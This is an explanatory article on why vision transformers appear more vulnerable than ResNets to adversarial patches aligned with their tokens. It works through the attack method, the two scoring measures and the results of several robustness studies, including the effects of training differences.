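# Why vision transformers may lose robustness to adversarial patches that match their tokens

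## What does it mean for an adversarial patch to match a transformer's token?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into a grid of equal squares, called tokens, and processes them as a sequence. An adversarial patch is a small square of pixels that an attacker changes to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The patch matches a token, or is "aligned" with it, when the two squares have the same size and position, so that the attacker controls every pixel of one token and no pixel of any other. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups found that aligned patches fool vision transformers more often than convolutional networks, the older family of image classifiers. They also found that this disadvantage shrinks or reverses when the attacker controls only part of a token.

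Early tests had suggested the opposite. In those tests, the attacker could change every pixel of an image, but only slightly. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) found that, with enough pre-training data, transformers were at least as robust as comparable convolutional networks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) found that transformers were more robust. After these findings, the patch results were surprising, since a patch the size of one token leaves more than 99% of the image unchanged.

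### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, which cuts an image of H×W pixels into squares of side t and turns each square into a token, giving HW/t² tokens. At the usual size of 224×224 pixels with t = 16, there are 14×14 = 196 tokens. Many papers also call these squares patches, so "patch size" may refer to the model's squares or to the attacker's patch.

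Each square has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The model puts these numbers in a row and multiplies them by a learned matrix to produce one vector per token, a step called patch embedding. In ViT-Base, the smallest model in the original paper, this vector also happens to have 768 entries. In DeiT-small, a compact vision transformer that most of the patch studies attack, it has 384. The model uses the same matrix for all 196 squares, then adds a learned position embedding to each vector because the colour values alone don't indicate where the square was in the image.

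The model also adds a class token to the front of the sequence, a vector that does not correspond to any part of the image. The class token collects information from the other tokens as it passes through the network, and after the last layer the model computes its answer from this token alone.

The most important property of the squares for an attacker is that they do not overlap. Shao and colleagues describe the patch embedding as a convolution whose window is t pixels wide and moves t pixels at a time, so every pixel enters exactly one token. An attacker who rewrites an aligned 16×16 patch sets all 768 inputs of one vector and leaves the other 195 image vectors unchanged. An attacker who controls only a quarter of the token can change only 192 of the 768 inputs, and since the map is linear, the vector can move in at most 192 independent directions. This shows why covering a whole token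 might differ in kind from covering part of it, though it does not establish how much harm either attacker can do.

A ResNet, the convolutional network in most of the comparisons, has no such grid. The design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) slides small filters, mostly 3×3, across the image and then across the resulting feature maps. When a 3×3 filter moves one pixel at a time, each pixel away from the border falls into nine overlapping windows. Some layers move the filter two positions at a time to shrink the map, and the network ends by averaging all remaining positions with equal weight.

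### How the tokens mix

Up to this point nothing in one token has affected any other. Self-attention changes that. In each attention layer, learned matrices turn every token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j together determine a score for the pair, and the value of token j is the content that token i takes in, in proportion to that score. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula, for language, and vision transformers took it over unchanged:

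$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The fraction is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The attention weight A_ij is thus the share of token i's update that comes from token j. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel (ViT-Base has 12), and a small network then processes each token separately.

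The exponential makes the weights sensitive to differences in score. With 197 tokens and equal scores, each token supplies about 0.5% of the update. If one token's score is 5 higher than all the others, its share rises to 148/(148 + 196), or about 43%, so one square out of 196 can in principle supply nearly half of what another token receives.

Vision transformers also differ from ResNets in how far information can travel in one layer. As Vaswani and colleagues point out, a self-attention layer connects every pair of positions, whereas a convolutional layer with a filter narrower than its input needs further layers to do so. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of vision transformers already attend to most of the image. An altered token can therefore influence the class token from the first layer on, while an altered region in a ResNet affects a neighbourhood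 that widens layer by layer. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) attribute the transformers' weakness to attention, though the attention formula alone shows only that this influence is possible.

### The patch attack, step by step

Most of the studies use some version of an attack that Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, developed against a convolutional network. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the model's own gradients. The attacker first chooses a place, written as a mask m that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Then the attacker discards the pixels in that place and fills it with new content δ, usually random noise at the start:

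$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch replaces the original pixels, whereas the older whole-image attacks add a faint disturbance to them.

The attacker then searches for patch pixels that make the model misclassify the image. The attacker runs the altered image through the model, computes the loss (a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct class) and takes its gradient with respect to the patch pixels. The attacker then changes the pixels by a small step along the gradient to raise the loss, clips them to the valid colour range and repeats. In Gu and colleagues' version, each step changes a colour value by 2/255 and the attack lasts 10,000 steps. About 128 steps in one direction take a value from black to full brightness, so the change is in effect unlimited. The attacker may also aim at a particular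 wrong class, as Karmon and colleagues did, which is harder.

The position of the patch strongly affects how powerful the attack is. Gu and colleagues specify a position aligned with a token and attack there. Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, compute the size of the gradient over each square of the image and attack the squares where it is largest. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, run a short attack of 20 steps at every candidate position, then continue for another 480 steps at the most promising fifth. An attack that fails on an image at one given position may well succeed when it searches all of them.

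The attacker tailors each patch to one image and one model, so it is not a sticker that a stranger could print and hold up to a camera. Gu and colleagues chose the white-box setting because patches meant to work on any image, or made without access to the model, reach only very low fooling rates when they cover a single token. The comparisons therefore measure a model's worst-case behavior, and are much weaker evidence of how often it would fail in real use.

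### Robust accuracy and fooling rate

The studies score their attacks in two ways. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), Joshi and colleagues, and Croce and Hein use robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Images that the model misclassified before the attack count as failures. Gu and colleagues use the fooling rate, Q/P, where P is the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack and Q is the number of those it misclassifies afterwards. A more robust model has a higher robust accuracy and a lower fooling rate.

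It is tempting to subtract one from 100 and get the other. That works only for a model with perfect accuracy on clean images. If P contained every image that a given model classifies correctly, the relation would be

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{fooling rate})$$

and the clean accuracy can be enough to reverse a ranking. Two of the models that Joshi and colleagues tested have clean accuracies of about 73.5% and 88.5%. Suppose an attack had a fooling rate of 50% on the first and 55% on the second. The second model would look worse by fooling rate, yet its robust accuracy would be 39.8% against 36.7%.

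Even this conversion does not apply to the numbers from Gu and colleagues, because their P contains only images that *both* models in a comparison classify correctly, which are probably easier than average. This matters little for their main pair, DeiT-small and ResNet-50. Their clean accuracies are 79.85% and 78.79%, so fooling rate and robust accuracy would rank them the same way unless the gap under attack were tiny. The difference between the measures becomes a problem when someone compares a fooling rate from one paper with a robust accuracy from another.

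An attack's success rate also depends on what counts as success. In one experiment that allowed values outside the normal pixel range, Karmon and colleagues' attack made the model predict the chosen wrong class with at least 90% confidence in 79% of trials. The same attack made that class the top prediction, at any confidence, in 91% of trials and caused some wrong prediction in 98%.

### Counting the tokens under a patch

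A 16×16 patch covers 256 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image, or 0.51%. How many tokens it touches depends on where it lies. Take one axis, let the patch have side p and the tokens side t, and let the patch start o pixels into a token, with o between 0 and t − 1. The number of tokens it touches along that axis is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{o+p-1}{t}\right\rfloor+1$$

The term o + p − 1 is the position of the patch's last pixel, and dividing it by t and rounding down gives the number of token borders the patch crosses. Multiplying the token counts for the two axes gives the total number of tokens touched. The next table shows the results for tokens of side 16, with the same offset on both axes. Its last column is the perturbation density, the share of a touched token's pixels that the attacker changes.

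| Patch side p | Offset o | Tokens touched | Attacked pixels in each | Perturbation density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 256 | 100% |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 64 | 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 64 | 25% |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 6.25% |
| 32 | 0 | 4 | 256 | 100% |

An 8×8 patch stays inside one 16×16 token along an axis if its offset from the token's left or top edge is 0 to 8 pixels, and crosses a border if the offset is 9 to 15. A 16×16 patch fits inside one token only when the two are exactly aligned. If it is shifted by one pixel in both directions, it covers 225 pixels of one token, 15 of each of two others and 1 of a fourth. A randomly placed 16×16 patch is rarely aligned, because a 224×224 image has 43,681 possible positions for it and only 196 aligned ones. In 87% of all positions, the patch touches four tokens.

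Whether a patch matches a token depends on both the patch and the model. Joshi and colleagues fix the attacked square at 16×16 pixels, but two of the models they list, DeiT3-Huge and CLIP-ViT/L, have names that indicate 14×14 tokens. On such a model, a 16×16 patch touches at least four tokens wherever it is placed. A ResNet has no tokens to match, so "aligned" only labels certain positions in the image.

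### Size, position and number are different questions

An attacker chooses the size of each patch, its position, and the maximum number of patches in an image, which is called the token budget, K. Papers on the subject tend not to separate these three choices, partly because changing one usually changes something else.

Mismatches in size are the hardest to interpret. Joshi and colleagues hold the number of patches, K, at 5 and shrink them from 16×16 to 8×8, 4×4 and finally single pixels. The attacker no longer fully controls any token, which is the effect of interest, but the total area also drops, from 1,280 pixels to 320, 80 and 5. A model might do better against the smaller patches for either reason. Gu and colleagues instead enlarge the patch to multiples of the token size. An aligned 32×32 patch gives the attacker four whole tokens, as four separate 16×16 patches would, except that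 the four tokens are neighbours. Such results help show how accuracy falls as more tokens are attacked, but they provide almost no evidence about mismatch.

Position is easier to isolate. Croce and Hein keep one 16×16 patch and compare the 196 aligned places with 169 others, each centred on a point where four tokens meet. The patch always covers 256 pixels, but it fills one whole token when aligned and a quarter of each of four tokens otherwise, so changing its position in this way also changes its density within each token.

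It also matters whether the patch is moved before or after it is optimized. Karmon and colleagues found that shifting a finished patch by one pixel was enough for a convolutional network, which has no tokens, to return to the correct class with high confidence. A patch's failure after such a shift is therefore little evidence about the effect of the token grid. To test whether misaligned patches are weaker, the attacker has to optimize the patch again at the new position.

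## How far does accuracy fall when one or a few whole tokens are attacked?

Two studies from New York University measured how accuracy falls as the number of attacked tokens rises. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) attacked eight models on 300 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. In a follow-up, Joshi and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on 28 models and 10,000 ImageNet images. Rewriting five tokens brought every DeiT model in both studies below 1% robust accuracy, while a 101-layer ResNet kept 9% in one study and 19% in the other. The results for a single token are much less settled, as a standard vision transformer scored 14% in the original study and 59% in the follow-up.

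The original study appeared in October 2021. The follow-up has no date, but it is most likely a 2023 workshop paper that was not included in the formal proceedings. It is on the website of the ArtofRobust Workshop, which met in 2023 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, but it is not among the 13 papers listed in the Computer Vision Foundation's *The 3rd Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2023).

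### How the attack chooses and rewrites tokens

The attacker starts by cutting the image into non-overlapping squares of side p. With p = 16, these squares coincide with the tokens of a standard vision transformer. The attacker cuts up a ResNet's input in the same way. On the unaltered image, the attacker then computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to every colour value x_i and gives each square b a score:

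$$S(b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i\in b}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}$$

The score is the length of the gradient inside the square. It measures how quickly the loss rises when the attacker nudges that square in the most harmful direction. The attacker keeps the K squares with the highest scores and changes them all together, in repeated steps:

$$x_b \leftarrow x_b + \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b}$$

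The step size η was 0.1 for nearly every model. The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or after 100 steps. The attacker tries K = 1, then K = 2, and so on, to find the smallest number of squares that causes a misclassification.

Ranking all 196 squares this way takes one gradient computation, whereas testing every position takes 196 short attacks. However, the score only describes the effect of tiny changes to the original image, so the ranking could miss a square that hardly matters when changed slightly but does a lot of damage when completely rewritten.

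The steps may also be too small. Gu and colleagues' attack uses steps of a fixed size, but here each change is proportional to the gradient, which is usually small when the model is very confident in the correct class. Some images that are still classified correctly after 100 steps would probably be misclassified after a longer attack. The robust accuracies in both studies are therefore upper limits on accuracy against the best possible attack, and these limits may be closer to the true value for some architectures than for others.

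### One token on 300 images

The next table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for six of the eight models in the 2021 study. A "distilled" model was also trained to reproduce the outputs of another network. A Wide ResNet is a ResNet with more channels in each layer.

| Model | No attack | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 88.70 | 13.62 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT | 85.71 | 17.27 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
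| DeiT, distilled | 87.70 | 17.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.38 | 19.90 | 4.65 | 0.33 | 0.0 |
| Wide ResNet | 87.04 | 26.57 | 9.96 | 0.66 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.71 | 49.50 | 32.22 | 8.64 | 1.66 |

According to the abstract, ResNets beat transformers by up to about 30 points when one token is attacked. That gap depends on ResNet-101, which is 31.6 points ahead of the distilled DeiT. Without ResNet-101, the largest gap in the table is 13 points, between the Wide ResNet and ViT-224. ResNet-50 is only 2.6 points ahead of DeiT and 29.6 points behind ResNet-101, so the difference between these two ResNets is about as large as the gap the abstract reports between ResNets and transformers.

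With only 300 images, the smaller gaps could easily be chance. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the accuracy under attack is √(0.199 × 0.801 / 300), or 2.3 points, for ResNet-50 and 2.2 points for DeiT. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the models would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 2.6 points. DeiT classified about 52 of the 300 images correctly under attack, and ResNet-50 about 60. Both models saw the same images, which probably makes the comparison a little more precise than this calculation suggests, but a difference of about eight images is still weak evidence for ranking the two architectures.

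Joshi and colleagues noted that DeiT did better than ViT against a one-token attack and credited distillation. That conclusion also calls for caution, because the accuracy of DeiT with and without distillation differed by only 0.67 points, or two images.

ResNet-101's lead is far too large to be chance. But because ResNet-50 did so poorly, it is unclear whether the lead comes from convolution in general or from something particular to ResNet-101. One table in the appendix labels the model "Resnet-101d", the name of a modified version of the original design. It was also the only model that the researchers attacked with a step size of 0.2. They say they searched for the best attack settings for each model, so the larger step was presumably meant to make the attack stronger, and no single step size suited every network.

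ViT-384, one of the two models missing from the table, scored just 1.33%, and Joshi and colleagues called it the most vulnerable of all. It takes larger images, of 384×384 pixels, and to compensate the researchers let the attacker rewrite three squares instead of one. Three squares are 0.52% of the larger image, nearly the same share as one square of a 224×224 image. As a comparison of areas this is fair. As a comparison of single tokens it isn't, because the attacker controlled three complete tokens. ViT-224 had already fallen to 0.9% with two. ViT-384's score is therefore no evidence that larger images make a transformer more vulnerable per token. (The other missing model, MLP-Mixer, uses tokens but no attention, and scored 26.91%.)

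The evidence that transformers are less robust is stronger when two tokens, which together make up 1% of the image, are attacked. The researchers wrote that transformer accuracy falls to zero at this point, which is nearly right. ViT-224 and DeiT each still classified about three of 300 images correctly, and the distilled DeiT classified none correctly. ResNet-50 classified about 14 correctly. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though ResNet-50 is hardly robust either at 4.65% accuracy.

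### Up to twenty tokens on 10,000 images

The follow-up made sampling error almost irrelevant. With 10,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.5 points. The study kept the limit of 100 steps, used a step size of 0.1 for every model, and added many newer networks, including several sizes of DeiT3, a later version of DeiT. These are the robust accuracies, in percent, of two transformers and two ResNets:

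| Model | No attack | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 85.03 | 59.46 | 39.95 | 10.46 | 0.70 |
| DeiT3-Base | 83.61 | 44.87 | 11.88 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.10 | 38.33 | 20.78 | 4.65 | 0.37 |
| ResNet101-D | 82.10 | 54.53 | 39.62 | 19.28 | 3.17 |

When one token is attacked, neither family is clearly more robust. Both transformers in the table beat ResNet-50. ViT-224 beats ResNet101-D by 4.9 points, and DeiT3-Large, at 55.27%, is level with ResNet101-D. Joshi and colleagues wrote that vision transformers were less robust than ResNet-101, but this is not true of ViT-224 at one token.

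The transformers also differ greatly from one another. At one token, the five DeiT3 models range from 21.34% for the smallest to 55.27% for DeiT3-Large, but the even larger DeiT3-Huge scores only 21.87%. Three models labelled ConvViT, which combine attention with ideas from convolutional networks, score 26.44%, 10.62% and 4.03%. Including CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, and Swin, a transformer with a different internal structure, widens the range to between 1.48% and 73.43%. Because the transformers vary so much, their average difference from convolutional networks is not very informative.

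When five tokens are attacked, most of the plain transformers lose nearly all their accuracy. All five DeiT3 models are below 1%, as is the distilled DeiT at 0.98%. ResNet-50 still has 4.65%, the Wide ResNet 3.22% and ResNet101-D 19.28%. Three versions of ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network, keep between 18% and 24%. ViT-224 has 10.46%, which is well below ResNet101-D and ConvNeXtV2 but more than twice the accuracy of ResNet-50. It is still ahead of ResNet-50 at ten tokens, though both are then below 1%. The study's general claim that convolutional networks do better at larger token budgets therefore doesn't hold for ViT-224 against the weaker ResNets. At 20 tokens, a tenth of the image, no model has more than 2.2%.

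The order changes with the budget because the models decline at different rates. One way to see this is to ask what share of the images that have survived so far each further token breaks. DeiT3-Base goes from 44.87% to 11.88% when the attacker gets a second token, so that token breaks 1 − 11.88/44.87, or 74%, of the survivors. For the third to fifth tokens, the average share per token is 1 − (0.20/11.88)^(1/3), again 74%. The same calculation for all four models gives:

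| Model | First token | Second token | Third to fifth, average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 30% | 33% | 36% |
| DeiT3-Base | 46% | 74% | 74% |
| ResNet-50 | 52% | 46% | 39% |
| ResNet101-D | 34% | 27% | 21% |

The share falls for both ResNets, as one would expect if images simply differ in how easy they are to break, since the easiest ones break first. For the transformers the share rises, slightly for ViT-224 and steeply for DeiT3-Base. The 2021 figures show the same pattern. The first token broke 85% of ViT-224's correctly classified images and the second broke 93% of the rest, while for ResNet-101 the shares were 42% and 35%.

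The damage from several altered tokens seems to add up faster in these transformers than in the ResNets. This may be because altered tokens reinforce one another inside the network, but it could also be a result of the attack's limit of 100 small steps. An attacker who can change more pixels can raise the loss further in those steps, so some images may have stayed correctly classified under the one-token attack only because the steps ran out. A longer one-token attack on the same images would help distinguish between the two explanations.

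The follow-up gives two conflicting figures for ConvNeXtV2-Huge's robust accuracy against a one-token attack, 73.28% in the main text and 61.76% in the full table of token budgets. The figures for the other 22 models that appear in both places are identical, and a gap of 11.5 points is far too large to be sampling error. The researchers attacked a larger square on this model, 24×24 pixels, to compensate for the size of its input, and perhaps they did so in only one of the two runs. The lower figure fits better with the model's other results, because it implies a fall of 17 points from one token to two, the same as for the Base and Large versions of ConvNeXtV2, whereas the higher figure implies a fall of 29. At 73.28%, ConvNeXtV2-Huge would be the most robust convolutional network against one token, but at 61.76% it would rank behind both of its smaller versions.

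### Why one token did less damage in the follow-up

Every model tested in both studies was more accurate under a one-token attack in the follow-up, but the gains varied widely. ViT-224 gained 46 points, the distilled DeiT 26, ResNet-50 18, the Wide ResNet 8 and ResNet-101 5. ViT-224 therefore went from 36 points behind ResNet-101 to 5 points ahead of it.

Sampling error cannot account for the 46-point change in ViT-224's score, which is more than 20 times the standard error of 2.0 points in the 2021 study. Easier images in the follow-up don't explain it either, because all five models were less accurate there without any attack, by about 4 to 9 points. This suggests that the 300 images used in 2021 were a somewhat easy sample, which should have raised the 2021 scores under attack, yet those scores were lower than the follow-up's.

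That leaves the models and the attack. Both studies took trained models from the same public library, but models with the same name can have different weights. The Wide ResNet's accuracy without attack dropped by 8.7 points, roughly twice as much as most of the others', so the two studies may have used different weights for at least this model.

The attack could also have changed while its stated settings stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues point out that each model rescales pixel values to its own range before processing them. The real colour change produced by a step size of 0.1 therefore depends on the model and on whether the attacker applies the step before or after rescaling. A small difference in the code could then make the attack much weaker on one network and barely affect it on another. This is speculation, since the follow-up doesn't explain the jump. But when ViT-224 can score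 either 14% or 59% under nominally the same attack, its true worst case is probably nearer the lower figure, or below it. Successful attacks are stronger evidence because they prove that the model can fail, while a failed attack may simply have missed a harmful change. If the weights were the same, the 2021 result is the more informative of the two.

For the same reason, the follow-up's ranking at one token deserves little weight. A weak attack could hide a disadvantage of transformers or make ResNets appear to have one. The collapse of the DeiT models at five tokens is much better supported, because it appears in both studies and on different versions of the model, and a stronger attack could not raise their accuracy. A stronger attack could still lower the ResNets' accuracy, so the size of the gap is less certain than the collapse.

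### When the changes are too faint to see

In all the experiments so far, the attacker could change the chosen squares without limit. The changes were often small, though, because the attack stops at the first misclassification, and the researchers describe some of their examples as nearly imperceptible. The 2021 study also included a version that guarantees small changes. After each step, the attacker clips every colour value to within a fixed distance of the original, so that the altered squares look the same as before.

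Joshi and colleagues give two different values for that distance. Their general description of the experiments gives eight grey levels, out of the 255 steps from black to full brightness. Their account of this experiment, the caption of its results and the appendix all give one grey level, which is almost certainly right. The sentence about eight levels looks like text left over from an earlier draft, since it appears again in the follow-up, which reports no results for faint changes.

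With a limit of one grey level, the robust accuracies in percent were:

| Model | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 68.77 | 50.83 | 15.28 |
| DeiT | 72.42 | 46.84 | 6.31 |
| DeiT, distilled | 68.77 | 54.15 | 16.61 |
| ViT-384 | 53.48 | 28.57 | 4.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.44 | 55.81 | 31.22 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.10 | 55.14 | 32.89 |
| Wide ResNet | 54.81 | 32.89 | 11.62 |

With one square, the transformers' and ResNets' scores are statistically indistinguishable. The three transformers that take 224×224 images score between 69% and 72%, and ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 score between 67% and 69%, each with a standard error of about 2.7 points. ViT-384 scores lower, but the attacker may again have had three times as many squares on it as on the other models.

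A gap opens at five squares, where ResNet-50 is 16 points ahead of ViT-224 and 25 points ahead of DeiT. Even the smaller difference is nearly five standard errors. The Wide ResNet is an exception, falling slightly below both ViT-224 and the distilled DeiT. ResNet-101 was 30 points ahead of ResNet-50 when the attacker could rewrite one square freely, but the two are level when the changes are faint, so whatever protects ResNet-101 seems to matter mainly against large changes.

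This version of the attack is the closest to the earlier work that found transformers at least as robust as ResNets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also limited changes to one grey level, but let the attacker change the whole image. Joshi and colleagues say their own result contradicts that finding, but both can be true because their attacker could change only five tokens instead of all 196. Most of the transformers tested here do worse than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 under the five-token attack. The weakness of individual tokens may matter less when the attacker can spread equally faint changes over the whole image. If both findings hold for the same models, the transformers' disadvantage must disappear somewhere between five and 196 tokens, but Joshi and colleagues tested no faint attack on more than five.

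## How much of the difference comes from training rather than architecture?

The two New York University studies attacked ready-made models, each with its own training settings. This is a good way to measure how fragile the available models are, but it can't show why one does worse than another. A transformer might do worse than a ResNet because of its tokens, its training images, the random changes made to those images (data augmentation), or the method that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range (normalization).

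Gu and colleagues listed these differences for four common models. BiT is a version of ResNet with large-scale pre-training.

| Model | Type | Pre-training | Strong augmentation | Weight standardization and group normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Convolutional | No | No | No |
| BiT | Convolutional | Yes | No | Yes |
| ViT | Transformer | Yes | No | No |
| DeiT | Transformer | No | Yes | No |

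The training differs in every row, so comparing a standard ResNet with DeiT also means comparing a network trained on plain photographs with one trained on heavily altered ones.

### One ResNet with different normalization

To find out how much such details matter, Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They varied the two techniques in the last column of the table. Weight standardization rescales the weights of each filter to a common mean and spread. Group normalization rescales a layer's outputs using averages from the image that the network is processing. It replaces batch normalization, which at test time uses fixed averages stored during training. The paper's supplement, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, gives these results for an attack with one adversarial patch:

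| Change to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy (%) | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 35.9 |
| Weight standardization | 93.6 | 51.3 |
| Group normalization | 92.0 | 52.6 |
| Both | 93.8 | 71.1 |

Together the two techniques nearly doubled the fooling rate but barely changed clean accuracy. None of these networks has tokens or attention. Input size had a smaller effect. The plain network's fooling rate was 42.2% with 48×48 images and 39.2% with 64×64 images.

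Group normalization may reduce robustness because a patch with extreme values can shift the averages, which changes how the network responds to the rest of the image. That wouldn't explain the effect of weight standardization, which only changes weights that are already fixed when the attack begins. Whatever the cause, a downloaded BiT could look much more fragile than a downloaded ResNet for reasons unrelated to convolution. The size of the effect may be different on ImageNet, though, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny and Gu and colleagues don't report the size of the patch they used there.

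### Training both families on the same recipe

For a fairer test, Gu and colleagues then paired DeiT-small (22 million parameters) with ResNet-50 (25 million), and DeiT-tiny (5 million) with ResNet-18 (12 million). They trained all four on ImageNet with the settings designed for DeiT, without distillation. The larger pair is well matched, with clean accuracies about one point apart. The smaller pair is less closely matched, because ResNet-18 has more than twice as many parameters as DeiT-tiny but lower clean accuracy (69.39% against 72.18%).

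With aligned patches and 10,000 attack steps, the fooling rates, in percent, were:

| Model | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 90.0 | 96.1 |

One patch fools DeiT-small twice as often as it fools ResNet-50. The two networks had the same training data, augmentation and schedule, so none of these can explain the difference by itself. This is the best evidence that something in the transformer's design makes it more vulnerable to aligned patches.

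The one-patch fooling rates in the table, 30.6% for ResNet-50 and 61.5% for DeiT-small, are averages over all 196 aligned positions, and they match the means of the per-position maps in the supplement. An attacker who chose the best position for each image would fool both networks more often, and the gap between them might be smaller or larger. But a few bad positions don't explain DeiT-small's disadvantage, because its fooling rate ranges from 42% to 78% across positions, while ResNet-50's ranges from 9% to 48%.

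Chance is also unlikely to explain the 31-point gap. Gu and colleagues averaged each rate over 19,600 attacked images, or 100 per position. Even if they used the same 100 photographs at every position, the gap would be more than four standard errors.

In the token-budget experiments, each further token did more damage to the transformers than the one before, but this may only be because the attack stopped after 100 steps. Gu and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, and their results show the same pattern. On DeiT-small, the first patch fools 61.5% of the images, the second fools 88% of those that survived the first, and the third fools 98% of the rest. On ResNet-50, the share rises from 31% to 41% and then levels off at 44%. The 100-step limit is still a concern because their successful attacks needed an average of 294 steps on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet-50, so a shorter attack of the same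 kind would have missed many of them.

DeiT-small was also more vulnerable than ResNet-50 when the attacker aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. One patch succeeded on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet-50. When the attacker could change each colour value by only eight grey levels, a 16×16 patch had little effect on either network, fooling DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%. With a 32×32 patch, which has the area of four tokens, the rates rose to 38.7% and 20.9%. The first New York University study found a similar pattern for even fainter changes.

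The matched pairs still differ in normalization. DeiT uses layer normalization, which rescales each token's values separately, while a standard ResNet uses batch normalization. Given how much normalization mattered on CIFAR-10, some of the gap could come from this difference rather than from tokens or attention. Gu and colleagues also used only one training recipe, which other researchers had tuned for the transformer. A recipe tuned for ResNets might change the size of the gap.

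### Natural damage reverses the ranking

The same four models rank the other way round when the damage is accidental. Gu and colleagues took 10,000 images that both models in a pair classified correctly, picked tokens at random, and applied 15 kinds of natural corruption to them at the highest severity, including noise, blur, snow and fog. The fooling rates, in percent, were:

| Model | 32 tokens | 96 tokens | 160 tokens | All 196 tokens |
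|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 43.4 | 49.8 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |

Severe corruption of nearly half the image changes DeiT-small's answer in 7.4% of cases, whereas a single optimized token changes it in 61.5%. This suggests that DeiT-small is vulnerable specifically to content an attacker has designed, since it isn't fragile in general and doesn't need every token intact.

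In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues found the same advantage under natural changes. DeiT-small handled corrupted, stylized and unusually difficult images better than ResNet-50, and they attributed most of the difference to its attention-based architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) identified several other parts of the transformer design that improve robustness.

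### Why better training closed the gap in another patch attack

Bai and colleagues found that a ResNet was about as robust to adversarial patches as a transformer once it had similar training. This seems to conflict with the results from the matched pairs. Croce and Hein cite the finding as a sign that the transformers' disadvantage might disappear when the training is similar.

Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 for 100 passes through the ImageNet training images. They first trained ResNet-50 with the older recipe, which lacks the kinds of augmentation that DeiT needs. The two models had almost identical accuracy on clean images, but under attack DeiT-small scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. They suspected that augmentation explained the gap, so they trained ResNet-50 with the same three techniques, alone and in combination: RandAug, which applies random edits to an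 image; MixUp, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

| Augmentation for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| RandAug | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| RandAug and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| All three, as for DeiT-small | 76.4 | 48.6 |

With all three, ResNet-50 was level with DeiT-small, and with the best combination it was about five points ahead. It kept that lead when the attacker could place ten patches instead of four, at 34.5% against 28.9%. Training alone therefore moved one architecture by up to 33 points. The unequal training had made the transformer look more robust relative to the ResNet than it was.

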